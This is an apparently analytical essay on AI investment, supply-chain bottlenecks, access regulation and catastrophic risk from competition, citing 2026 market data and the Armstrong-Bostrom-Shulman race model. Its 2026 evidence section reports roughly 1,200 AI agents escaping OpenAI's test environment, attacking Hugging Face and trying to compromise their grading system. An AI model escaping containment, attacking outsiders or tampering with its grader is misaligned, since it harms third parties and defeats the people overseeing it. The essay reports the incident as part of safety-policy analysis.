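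A shortage explains much of the increase. According to SemiAnalysis, by March 2026 customers had booked all the capacity due to open before late summer. SemiAnalysis helps arrange rentals, so it has a financial interest in the market, but rising rents in several datasets support its account. Second-hand prices have also depended on supply. Philpot reports in *Used GPUs for AI* that used H100s sold for as much as $50,000 in mid-2024, more than new ones, and that their prices fell sharply as supply recovered.

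Chip rental prices during a shortage are little help in predicting prices after a crash. Suppose an H100 costs $0.60 an hour to power, cool and house, and a newer chip does four times the work for $1.20. The work an H100 does in an hour then costs $0.60 on the H100 and $0.30 on the newer chip. While customers will pay $2 for that work, both chips are worth running. If demand falls so far that the newer chips can handle all of it, competition could push the price towards $0.30, and owners would switch their H100s off. If some H100s are still needed, the price has to stay at $0.60 or more to keep them running.

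A fall in rents would hurt the owners but help anyone who wanted cheap computing. Kshirsagar imagines a bust in 2027 that leaves a data centre full of two-year-old H100s, which he calls "comparatively worthless". He is probably right that old chips wouldn't be enough for a start-up that wants to challenge Google or Microsoft, but they would be enough for a university that wants to analyse medical scans. Much of the stranded equipment would also be newer than he supposes. If companies double their purchases every year, about half of all the chips they have bought are less than a year old.

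An H100 becomes obsolete because Nvidia keeps designing better chips and customers keep buying them. If a crash stopped most of that spending, existing chips would stay competitive for longer. If only the weaker companies failed and Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta kept buying, old chips would lose value as quickly as before. Either way, the public would get perhaps several years of cheap computing from the chips, compared with decades of use from railway track.

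### Buildings and power

Kshirsagar cites a McKinsey projection that about 60 percent of AI infrastructure spending over five years will go to computing hardware, 25 percent to power and cooling, and 15 percent to construction. So about 40 percent would go to power equipment, cooling equipment and buildings that could outlast several generations of chips.

New hardware for a finished data centre would cost its owner $60 billion for every $40 billion already spent on the site and its power supply, or 1.5 times as much. That ratio is within Qwest's range for lighting fibre. But telecom investors hadn't bought the equipment for the fibre they left unlit, so most of their unused investment was in the durable part of the network. AI investors are buying the chips at the same time as the buildings, so a larger share of their money would be in equipment that ages quickly.

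Old data centres may not suit new chips. Rajgopal points out that newer chips can need different buildings, power and cooling. A grid connection or power station built for a data centre is easier to reuse, because a factory or a town could use the electricity. But its value depends on location, and a large power line to a remote site is of limited use if nobody else wants to move there.

### Who keeps the gains

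Kshirsagar also worries that AI suppliers will take the gains that railways and utilities had to leave to their customers. Railways charged by weight and distance, and utilities by the kilowatt-hour. Regulators eventually limited those rates, but nobody limits what an AI developer can charge per token.

A price per token doesn't give the developer a share of the customer's profit, just as a price per kilowatt-hour doesn't give a utility one. Suppose a law firm saves $1,000 in staff time on a contract and pays a developer $30, the 3 percent ratio that Redwood Research estimated. If a rival does the work equally well for $20, the first developer can't raise its price to $900, however much it knows about the law firm. It could charge far more only for work that no rival could do. A bust could make such work more common by removing rivals.

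Kshirsagar also argues that a railway couldn't see which farms were most profitable, whereas an AI supplier can see from its customers' requests what they are building. OpenAI and Anthropic state in their standard business terms that they don't train models on customers' data by default. This protects a customer's documents better than its business idea, because the supplier can tell from its own invoices that a code editor has become one of its fastest-growing customers, without reading any requests.

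Anthropic and OpenAI have both entered the market for coding tools built on their models. Cursor built its business on a code editor that used models from both companies. In 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Code and OpenAI launched Codex, which do much of the same work. In June 2025, Anthropic also cut most of the direct access to Claude for Windsurf, another code editor, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf.

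Railways were less confined to their own business than Kshirsagar's comparison with farming suggests. Several Pennsylvania railways owned coal mines and competed with the mining companies whose coal they carried. In 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying most goods of their own across state lines. So the limit he thinks AI lacks came partly from law, and Congress imposed it long after railways had begun competing with their customers.

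Competition from a model developer threatens Cursor's profits, but it doesn't necessarily harm the programmers who use these tools. They have more choice and may get better tools for less money. These programmers are like the farmers in Kshirsagar's railway example, while Cursor is more like a grain merchant who buys transport and sells to someone else. The programmers would lose if developers used their control of the models to drive out independent tools and then raised prices.

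His account of the alliances between laboratories and cloud companies is also out of date. He describes OpenAI as dependent on Microsoft and Anthropic as tied to Amazon. In November 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of capacity from Amazon, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion from Microsoft. SemiAnalysis reports that laboratories also sign four- and five-year contracts with independent cloud companies. Using several cloud companies makes a laboratory harder for any one of them to control, but it still has to pay them all.

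If AI suppliers took most of their customers' gains, they might earn enough to avoid a bust, as Kshirsagar acknowledges. A bust would suggest that they had not taken most of the gains, or that the gains were small. His bleakest outcome, in which the public gets neither cheap infrastructure nor low prices, would therefore occur only if many suppliers failed, the few survivors raised their prices, and new competitors found it too difficult to enter.

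### Models, methods and people

Kshirsagar regards open-weight models as the main exception to his argument, because people could keep using them after their developers failed. These models would still fall behind if richer companies kept improving their own.

Cheap chips would make the largest open models much easier to use. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, needs at least 18 H100s. At $2.35 an hour per chip, a university would pay about $370,000 a year to run it continuously. If a crash cut the rent to $0.70, the bill would fall to about $110,000.

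More efficient software could either reduce demand for AI hardware or help sustain it. Kshirsagar treats it as a threat to the hardware's value, since customers might need less hardware. *Какая амортизация GPU?* suggests that more efficient models let old chips do more work and so keep them in demand. Users gain in both cases, but unpublished methods may be lost when companies fail, unless somebody buys the rights or hires the staff.

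People did take skills from the telecom bust and the failures before it into later work. One engineer in the NANOG discussion had looked after nine modems for a small internet provider and later obtained Amazon's first block of internet addresses. Another had sold his internet company in 1999 for three cents on the dollar and gone to work on Linux for small devices. These are anecdotes, and AI researchers' knowledge may become outdated faster than a network engineer's. But someone who has learned to train a large model can teach others without owning a data centre.

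The hopeful argument that an investment bust leaves useful assets behind holds only partly for AI. Open models, skills, and well-placed buildings and power supplies could remain useful for a long time, but most of the money goes to chips, which would probably provide cheap computing for only a few years. Any benefit as lasting as the railways' would therefore probably have to come from the smaller part of the investment.

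## Scarce inputs and distribution

Rents for old AI chips rose in 2026 because customers could not get enough new ones. Shortages like this seem to confirm one of the most popular lessons from the history of technology, that lasting power belongs to whoever controls something other companies need:

1. The Bell System dominated American telephones for decades because rivals needed its local lines.
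2. AI developers need chips, computing capacity and access to users, and a few companies control these.
3. So those companies will have lasting power over AI, whichever developer has the best model.

### What counts as a bottleneck

A bottleneck is an input or channel that rivals need and can't easily replace. A rural telephone company with a tiny share of the country's lines has one, because callers can't reach its customers any other way. A large market share alone doesn't create a bottleneck. A bakery that sells 90 percent of a town's bread doesn't have one if anyone with an oven can open another bakery.

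A shortage of a scarce input ends when there is enough supply for buyers to get what they want. A bottleneck would remain even if the supply doubled overnight, because the same company would still decide who got the input and at what price.

Local lines were the bottleneck in AT&T's Bell System. In the 1970s a newcomer, MCI, built its own long-distance links between cities, but its calls still had to start and finish on local lines, which in most places belonged to Bell. Bell refused some of the connections MCI wanted, and it had a motive to do so because it sold long-distance calls itself. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), an appeals court asked whether a monopolist controlled an essential facility, whether a competitor could reasonably duplicate it, whether the monopolist had denied access, and whether it could feasibly have provided access. AT&T had agreed in 1982 to give up its local companies,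 which removed the motive to refuse connections to long-distance rivals.

Default settings are a weaker kind of control, because users can change them. In the 1990s Microsoft included Internet Explorer in Windows and stopped computer makers from removing it. Many people used the browser they were given, and Netscape lost its lead. In 2021 Google paid Apple, Samsung and others $26.3 billion to make its search engine the default, according to evidence in the American antitrust case that led a court to restrict such deals. The court found that Bing, the default in Microsoft's Edge browser, handled about 80 percent of searches there. That figure overstates the effect of the default, since people who prefer Google often install Chrome instead. Defaults give lasting power when most users see too little difference between products to bother changing.

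### Measuring concentration

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares the layers of the AI stack on a single scale, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI):

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + …)

where each s is one supplier's share of the market. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four equal firms score 2,500. American antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

| Layer | Largest supplier | Share | HHI |
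|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML | 100% | 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | About 90% | 8,100 |
| AI accelerators | Nvidia | About 86% | At least 7,400 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix | 50% | About 3,900 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Amazon | 26% | At least 1,290 |
| Model usage on OpenRouter | Not stated | 19% | About 1,150 |

The cloud shares are for the third quarter of 2026 and come from TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). The memory shares are for the second quarter and come from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). The other shares come from Akimitsu, and the one for accelerators is only an analyst estimate.

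Akimitsu argues that a high score in these markets shows a bottleneck, because no AI company can skip the step. But companies that need memory can still choose between SK hynix and Samsung. The score also depends on whether market shares are counted by firm or by country. Developers of frontier models score about 500 by firm and more than 5,000 by country.

Akimitsu is more persuasive on how a bottleneck does damage. When an input is a small share of a product's cost, a rise in its price adds little to that cost, so the danger is losing access to it. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips. If gallium were 0.1 percent of a chip's cost, doubling its price would raise that cost by only 0.1 percent, but a manufacturer that couldn't get any gallium couldn't make the chip.

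Accelerators, the processors that train and run models, are different because they are so expensive that Nvidia can substantially raise the cost of AI infrastructure through price alone. If computing hardware is 60 percent of that cost, as in the projection Kshirsagar cites, a 10 percent rise in hardware prices adds 6 percent to the total.

### Lithography, fabrication and memory

ASML, a Dutch company, is the clearest bottleneck in the stack because it is the only maker of the machines that print the finest chip patterns with extreme-ultraviolet light. If it built twice as many, customers would wait less, but they would all still depend on it.

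TSMC is a bottleneck, and its capacity is also short. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that its most advanced manufacturing and packaging were still in short supply in the third quarter, with Nvidia and Apple taking most of the capacity. Packaging joins processors and memory into a single unit. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry estimates of TSMC's packaging capacity at just over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027. That expansion could end the shortage while still leaving most of the work with TSMC.

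*TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) describes some demand moving from TSMC to other chip manufacturers and packaging companies. GlobalFoundries has also agreed to make interposers, the silicon layers that connect chips inside a package, for TSMC from 2028. That agreement adds interposer supply but doesn't give Nvidia an alternative to TSMC.

Neither ASML nor TSMC sells AI models, so neither has Bell's reason to shut out a particular developer, and both generally gain from having more AI companies as customers. They can still raise prices, and a disaster or government order could cut off supply.

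Memory looks much less like a bottleneck. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make essentially all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sits beside AI processors, but they compete for the same orders. Samsung's share rose from 21 to 33 percent in one quarter. The investment firm Bernstein estimates that Samsung then overtook SK hynix, with third-quarter HBM sales of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion (Kwon, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). Bernstein based this on export statistics, so the lead may not be real. A research firm had earlier reported that technical problems delayed SK hynix's newest memory, which would have given Samsung an opening.

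A fourth company, China's CXMT, has entered the market for ordinary memory. It had 9 percent of the market in the third quarter, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026), though analysts say its share could fall as the Korean companies ship more of their newest products. More supply should reduce memory makers' bargaining power over their customers, unless the makers cooperate with each other. Samsung and the predecessor of SK hynix pleaded guilty in 2005 to fixing memory prices.

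### Google's challenge to Nvidia

Building more chip factories wouldn't remove Nvidia's software advantage. Programmers have written AI software for its CUDA platform since 2007, and moving that software to another company's chips can take a lot of work. This is like moving a Windows program to a Macintosh, except that the largest customers can afford to do it. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. If rewriting its software for another chip cost $50 million, that would be about 0.6 percent of the bill. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the company already runs on chips from Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Google. A university laboratory has much less to spend and is more dependent on CUDA.

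Google is Nvidia's most serious challenger. It developed its tensor processing units (TPUs) with Broadcom for its own use, and now sells them to other companies. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned more AI computing power than anyone else at the end of 2025, thanks to these chips. The Straits Times' *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips* (2026) lists Apple, Meta and Oracle among the customers. It also cites a forecast that TPU sales outside Google's cloud will grow from $12 billion in 2026 to more than $135 billion by 2028.

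According to Asianet Newsable's *More Pain For NVDA?*, the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo estimates that Anthropic will want around 14 million TPUs over 2028 and 2029 combined, and OpenAI around 12 million. He adds that Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive has helped Google discuss long-term plans with customers. The two laboratories' chips would make up at least about four-fifths of the shipments Kuo forecasts for those years. That would leave few for Google and everyone else, so supply may fall short of demand.

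Google's entry into the AI chip market weakens Nvidia's position but not TSMC's, because TPUs also need advanced manufacturing, packaging and memory. Google sells Gemini in direct competition with Claude and ChatGPT, whereas Nvidia publishes models mainly to sell chips. A laboratory that switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's therefore gives a direct rival more control over the laboratory's costs.

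### Power and cloud capacity

No single company controls the power for data centres, but a new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, up from less than two in 2008. New transmission lines can take four to eight years to build. This is a shortage by the definition above, but it can outlast dozens of leading models. A company that already has a large connection could keep its advantage long enough to decide who can compete.

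Cloud computing is easier to enter. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon's share fell by three percentage points in a year while Google's rose by three. Anthropic and SpaceX also entered the list of the ten largest suppliers. But these figures cover all cloud infrastructure, and AI services are only about a third of that. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the AI computing power it tracked at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Ownership of the chips therefore became more concentrated even as customers gained more places to rent them.

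### Investors that are also suppliers

Cloud companies influence the laboratories in several ways. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports that Google has invested about $23 billion in Anthropic and Amazon about $18 billion. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* puts Amazon's investment at $13 billion and reports that Amazon holds non-voting shares and has no seat on Anthropic's board.

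Anthropic has also promised to buy computing from its investors. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts the minimum commitments at $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. Anthropic told investors that moving its work to other suppliers would be "costly, time-consuming". But the suppliers also depend on Anthropic. Amazon has built a data-centre campus for Anthropic's models and would have trouble replacing so large a customer, whereas Bell faced no comparable risk from MCI.

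The cloud companies also sell Claude. They bill the customer, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. These sales accounted for 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. For each dollar of revenue, Anthropic spent about 15 cents on answering customers' requests and 19 cents on reaching customers through partner fees and marketing.

Anthropic warned investors that these companies could favour their own models. Amazon's economic stake of roughly 9 percent wouldn't prevent this, because Amazon would lose only about 9 cents for every dollar of profit Anthropic lost. Amazon's fees and computing sales give it a stronger reason to keep selling Claude.

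Laboratories are trying to become less dependent on suppliers. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres, though it would still need another company's chips to fill them.

Much of the money spent on models goes to other layers of the stack, whichever developer is ahead. Anthropic's total computing bill for the half-year was 55 percent of its revenue, and fees to cloud companies and other sales partners took at least another 17 percent. If its customers had moved to OpenAI, much of their money would still have paid for chips and data centres. The personal computer industry was similar, in that clone makers replaced one another while Microsoft and Intel supplied nearly all of them. In AI, only some of the surrounding layers are stable. ASML's and TSMC's positions look secure, but the order among memory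 makers and cloud companies is already changing.

### Phones, browsers and office suites

Google puts Gemini in Gmail and Docs, Samsung puts it on its phones, and Apple has made Google its main partner for generative AI. Microsoft builds OpenAI's technology into its products. The Gemini app had reached a billion users by the third quarter of 2026, according to IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026). That figure doesn't separate people who chose Gemini from those who found it already on their phones.

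ChatGPT became popular as a website and a downloaded app, so a chat assistant doesn't need to be the default to succeed. Many people also use more than one assistant. For answering questions, a much better product can overcome the advantage of being a phone's default, as Chrome did against Internet Explorer.

An assistant that acts for the user needs access to other apps. To find a flight in an email, move a meeting and message a colleague, for example, it has to work inside the mail, calendar and messaging apps. On an iPhone, Apple decides whether a rival's assistant can do this. The rival can't build another route to those functions, and Apple offers an assistant of its own. If such tasks become important, Apple's control over access will resemble Bell's control of local telephone lines more closely than anything in the chip industry does. The user can still buy another phone, but probably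 won't do so just to change assistants.

### The Telecommunications Act of 1996

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, sees the Telecommunications Act of 1996 as a model for AI policy. The act required local telephone companies to connect with new competitors and lease them parts of their networks. In Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), Wheeler argues that the act's strength was that it addressed chokepoints without predicting which technology would win. For AI, he proposes fair and non-discriminatory access to computing, models and distribution, subject to safety and national security. An expert agency would oversee safety, consumer protection and other effects.

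Wheeler admits that "scale won" in the decades after the act. Much of the old AT&T came back together through mergers, and local cable operators combined into a few national companies. He concludes that competition needs constant vigilance. The same history could mean that access rules can't prevent consolidation for long where economies of scale are strong.

Mandatory access can also discourage investment. Suppose a company can lay fibre to a home for $1,000, with an even chance of earning $2,400 or nothing. Its expected return is $1,200, so it builds. If rivals can lease successful lines at a regulated price that reduces the $2,400 to $1,200, while the company alone bears the losses on failed lines, its expected return falls to $600 and it doesn't build. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a case about duties under the 1996 act, the Supreme Court warned that forced sharing could reduce the incentive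 to invest for both the owner and its rivals.

The evidence from telephones is mixed. The FCC freed most new fibre to homes from the leasing rules in 2003, and Verizon began a large fibre programme the following year. But cable companies were also taking Verizon's internet customers, which gave the company another reason to build.

Legislators can also draw the boundary in the wrong place. The act focused on local telephone lines, but much of the later competition came from mobile phones and cable. It also treated telecommunications and information services differently, and the FCC moved broadband between the two categories several times. A 2023 law guaranteeing access to GPT-4 would have become outdated even faster, since more than a dozen laboratories had higher-ranked models by late 2024.

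A government can let inspectors examine a model without opening it to competitors, just as it inspects nuclear plants that are closed to the public. Wheeler claims that safety oversight requires open access because nobody can audit a system they can't examine, but only the inspectors need to examine it.

### What access would mean for AI

An equal-access rule would be hardest to apply to chips. A local telephone line with spare capacity could carry MCI's calls as well as Bell's, but a chip that Anthropic is using can't train a start-up's model at the same time. If customers want 150 chips and TSMC can make only 100, the rule can ration those 100 but can't increase supply. Sharing them in proportion to orders would encourage customers to order more than they need, and sharing them by past purchases would favour Nvidia and Apple.

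An equal-access rule for cloud computing could require Google to offer outside laboratories the same prices and waiting times as its own Gemini team. To enforce it, regulators would have to compare contracts signed years apart for different chips, and much of the capacity is already promised to particular customers. Rules that made it cheaper to move data and software to another cloud would be easier to enforce.

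A rule requiring developers to provide access to their models could have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf's direct use of Claude. But customers can usually find another model, which weakens the case for such a rule. Developers would also need exceptions for dangerous uses and suspected distillation, which they could abuse to exclude competitors.

Phones are the best fit because Apple could let users choose an assistant and give it the same permissions as Apple's own without using up anything scarce. The main drawback would be weaker security, since a badly made assistant with access to someone's messages could do a lot of harm. Requiring certification could reduce that risk, provided Apple didn't control the certification.

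The lesson about bottlenecks applies to AI, but to fewer companies than current shortages suggest. ASML and TSMC are likely to keep their power as supply grows, but they have little reason to use it against particular developers. Apple, Google and Microsoft have more reason to use theirs that way, and their control over what assistants can do on phones and in office software could last through many generations of models.

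## Catastrophic risk and the case for more competitors

Wheeler's plan for open access to AI makes an exception for safety. Telephone regulators seldom needed such an exception, and many people who want more competition in AI leave it out:

1. New suppliers of telephones, calls and internet services brought lower prices and new products once incumbents had to let them connect.
2. Open access to models and computing would bring more suppliers into AI.
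3. So it would serve the public in the same way.

The argument's unstated premise is that an extra supplier does little harm to people who never deal with it. AT&T used to deny this about telephones. It barred customers from attaching other companies' equipment, saying this could damage the network. It even applied the ban to the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that clipped onto the mouthpiece to keep conversations private. The FCC sided with AT&T, but an appeals court overruled the commission in 1956. In 1968 the FCC allowed the Carterfone, which linked two-way radios to telephone lines, and it later set technical standards that any manufacturer could meet. The network kept working, and customers got answering machines and cheap modems.

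AT&T had exaggerated the danger, and even a badly made telephone could do only limited damage. Some AI models could do much more.

### Three sizes of harm

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. If a criminal pays for a model and uses it to attack a hospital, the hospital bears a cost of a sale it had no part in. Such harm is hard to prevent because many AI capabilities are dual-use, meaning they serve both civilian and military or harmful purposes. A model that can find flaws in a company's software for its engineers can also find them for a thief.

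Ordinary harm affects a limited number of people, and somebody can usually compensate them. A shop that gets bad tax advice from a model can complain, sue or change supplier, so competition should reduce this kind of harm. Systemic harm hits many organisations at once because they depend on the same product. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights in several countries. Having more suppliers also helps with systemic harm, because fewer customers share any one fault. Catastrophic harm, such as an engineered pandemic, is too large for any company to compensate and may be impossible to undo. Each additional developer of a model that could cause such harm adds another chance of it happening.

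Suppose three developers together sell a billion tasks a year at $10 each. A fourth enters, and the price falls to $9, which saves customers $1 billion a year. But each developer has a 0.1 percent chance per year of causing an accident that costs outsiders $2 trillion. The fourth developer therefore adds $2 billion a year of expected harm, twice what customers save. The price doesn't include that cost, and a developer worth $100 billion could pay for only 5 percent of the damage from an accident before it went bankrupt.

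The result reverses if rivals also strengthen defence. If competition leads to better tools for repairing software, and these cut each developer's risk to 0.06 percent, expected harm falls from $6 billion a year with three developers to $4.8 billion with four. In general, adding a developer to an existing n reduces total expected harm if the risk from each one falls by a fraction greater than 1/(n + 1). Adding a fourth developer would have to cut the risk from each by more than 25 percent, but adding an eleventh would have to cut it by only about 9 percent. Nobody knows the real figures, so this calculation can't settle whether entry is worthwhile.

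### Racing to be first

Competition may also change how careful each developer is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

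A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards its rivals. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters relative to cutting precautions. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race, and when it is small, a team can gain a lot by cutting precautions.

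Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, even its own, and all choose the same s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting another team win. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

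The teams take full precautions if μ is at least en, the level of enmity multiplied by the number of teams. Otherwise, safety falls as either enmity or the number of teams rises. With μ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability or everyone's. At an enmity of 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

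| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams reduce the risk only when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. The table also shows that teams can become more reckless when they learn how close their rivals are.

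The model explains how developers could cut corners even though a disaster would ruin them too. But it assumes a single race with a single winner. Frontier developers race again with every model generation, so they have less to gain from gambling on any one round. The model also leaves out customers and regulators who might reward caution. On the other hand, it assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. A real developer in fifth place can cause one too, so this assumption makes the model understate the danger from extra competitors.

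### Evidence from 2026

The clearest evidence of danger to outsiders is in cybersecurity. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level on the company's own scale. The rating describes the model's capabilities rather than any harm it has caused.

An incident in July did affect an outsider. About 1,200 AI agents escaped the closed environment where OpenAI was testing them, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. Hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models. They also tried to compromise the system grading them. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI hadn't released, so customers could not have prevented the attack by choosing a more careful supplier.

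Every new company that builds such models has to test them, so each one adds a place where a similar accident can happen. However, keeping newcomers out would not have protected Hugging Face, because the developer that lost control was one of the largest and richest in the industry.

The same capability also helped defenders in 2026. Anthropic announced in April that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws on its own, and that selected partners were already using it to find and fix them. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. The timing doesn't prove that the model caused the increase. If it did, the increase is mostly good news, because organisations usually publish a fix along with the flaw. But computers remain exposed until their owners install the fix.

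Anthropic's partners had a head start on attackers because the company didn't sell Mythos to everyone at once. An equal-access rule like the one for telephone lines would have removed that head start unless it made an exception for dangerous capabilities.

The evidence on biology is weaker. A randomised trial published in 2026 compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet, and found no significant difference in how many completed a set of laboratory tasks. The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks, and the trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. It used models from mid-2025, so it can't show how late-2026 models would perform. Still, it is evidence against the claim that chatbots had already enabled complete amateurs to do difficult laboratory work.

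### Nuclear power, aviation and vaccines

Nuclear power, whose accidents can do more harm to outsiders, may be a better guide to these risks than telephones. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators there recovered, but those at Three Mile Island didn't hear about the problem, and a similar fault led to a partial meltdown at their plant in 1979. American utilities then set up an institute to share incident reports and inspect one another's plants. They already had a financial reason to care about one another's safety. Since 1975, if an accident at one plant costs more than its own insurance covers, the owners of other reactors have had to contribute to a common fund, though the law caps the total.

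AI developers could adopt both arrangements. But most American utilities in 1979 were local monopolies that lost no customers by helping each other, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same businesses. Nuclear inspectors can also count reactors and weigh uranium, whereas a copy of Kimi K3 fits on a single hard drive and nobody can recall it.

Aviation is the most encouraging precedent for people who want more competitors. Congress voted in 1978 to end federal control of airline fares and routes. New airlines entered and fares fell, while fatal accidents kept getting rarer. Every airline still had to meet the same safety rules, and investigators published what they learned from each crash. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes to learn from, and waiting for one would be dangerous. Aviation regulation has also failed at times. The American regulator let Boeing do much of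 the checking of the 737 MAX, and two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people.

One bad supplier can harm people who never used its product, as happened with the polio vaccine. In April 1955, the American government licensed several companies to make a new vaccine, and one of them, Cutter Laboratories, sold batches that contained live virus. These paralysed about 200 people and killed ten, including relatives and neighbours of vaccinated children. The government suspended vaccination and tightened the tests, then resumed with several manufacturers rather than restricting production to one for safety.

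The aviation and vaccine analogies support letting in new suppliers that pass the same tests as everyone else. This approach is harder to apply to AI. A laboratory can check a batch of vaccine for live virus, but no test reliably shows that a frontier model will behave as well outside the laboratory as it did inside, and the Hugging Face attack began during a test.

### Resilience and licensing

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think AI policy should not start from the risk of catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly. They also doubt that developers can prevent misuse by making the model itself safe. A marketer and a fraudster can ask a model for the same persuasive email without revealing their purpose, so Narayanan and Kapoor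 would rather improve the filters that protect the recipient.

Under the approach Narayanan and Kapoor call resilience, governments would make society better at withstanding attacks and recovering from them, instead of limiting who can build powerful models. They warn that such limits would concentrate AI in a few companies and create single points of failure, so rules meant to prevent catastrophic harm could increase systemic harm.

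Licensing would also favour incumbents. If a licence required safety work costing $50 million a year, that would be less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, but most start-ups couldn't pay it. Governments could spare them by licensing only models above a certain level of capability, though any newcomer trying to reach the frontier would still have to pay.

The case for resilience is strong in software, where engineers can often fix a flaw within days and AI can help them find it. It is weaker in biology, because developing a vaccine and giving it to a whole population takes months at best. Slow adoption also offers little protection from accidents during development, since OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face when no business had adopted the model.

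### Agreements to slow down

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that developers could try to escape a race by agreeing on precautions, merging or starting joint projects, but American competition law makes some of these difficult. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually condemn a bare agreement between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or limit output without weighing the reasons for it. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which compares the benefits to competition with the harm.

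An agreement to delay new models looks a lot like an agreement to limit output. A safety motive may not make it legal, because of the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable, even where safety was at stake. One antitrust expert in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, thinks the decision arguably prevents officials from balancing lost competition against safety at all. This is a problem for AI developers because the usual reason for a joint pause is that competition has become dangerous.

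Jonas Schuett and Jide Alaga proposed in 2023 that a developer should stop work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers should then stop work on similar models. They would all resume once they had adequate safeguards. Felstead assesses four versions of the scheme:

| Version | How a pause comes about | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
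| Contract | Developers promise one another to pause | High; a court may treat it as a limit on output |
| Shared auditor | Each developer promises the same auditor to pause if anyone's model fails | Uncertain; independent, objective tests would help the defence |
| Legal duty | A law or regulation requires the pause | None for obeying it |

Other forms of cooperation are easier to defend. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, and Felstead thinks joint testing and accident reporting are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. A federal law on joint research guarantees rule-of-reason treatment for many such projects. Participants that notify the government are liable only for actual damages rather than triple damages. But the law excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product, so it may not cover a pause. Felstead suggests amending it to allow pauses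 that are transparent, limited in time and open to review.

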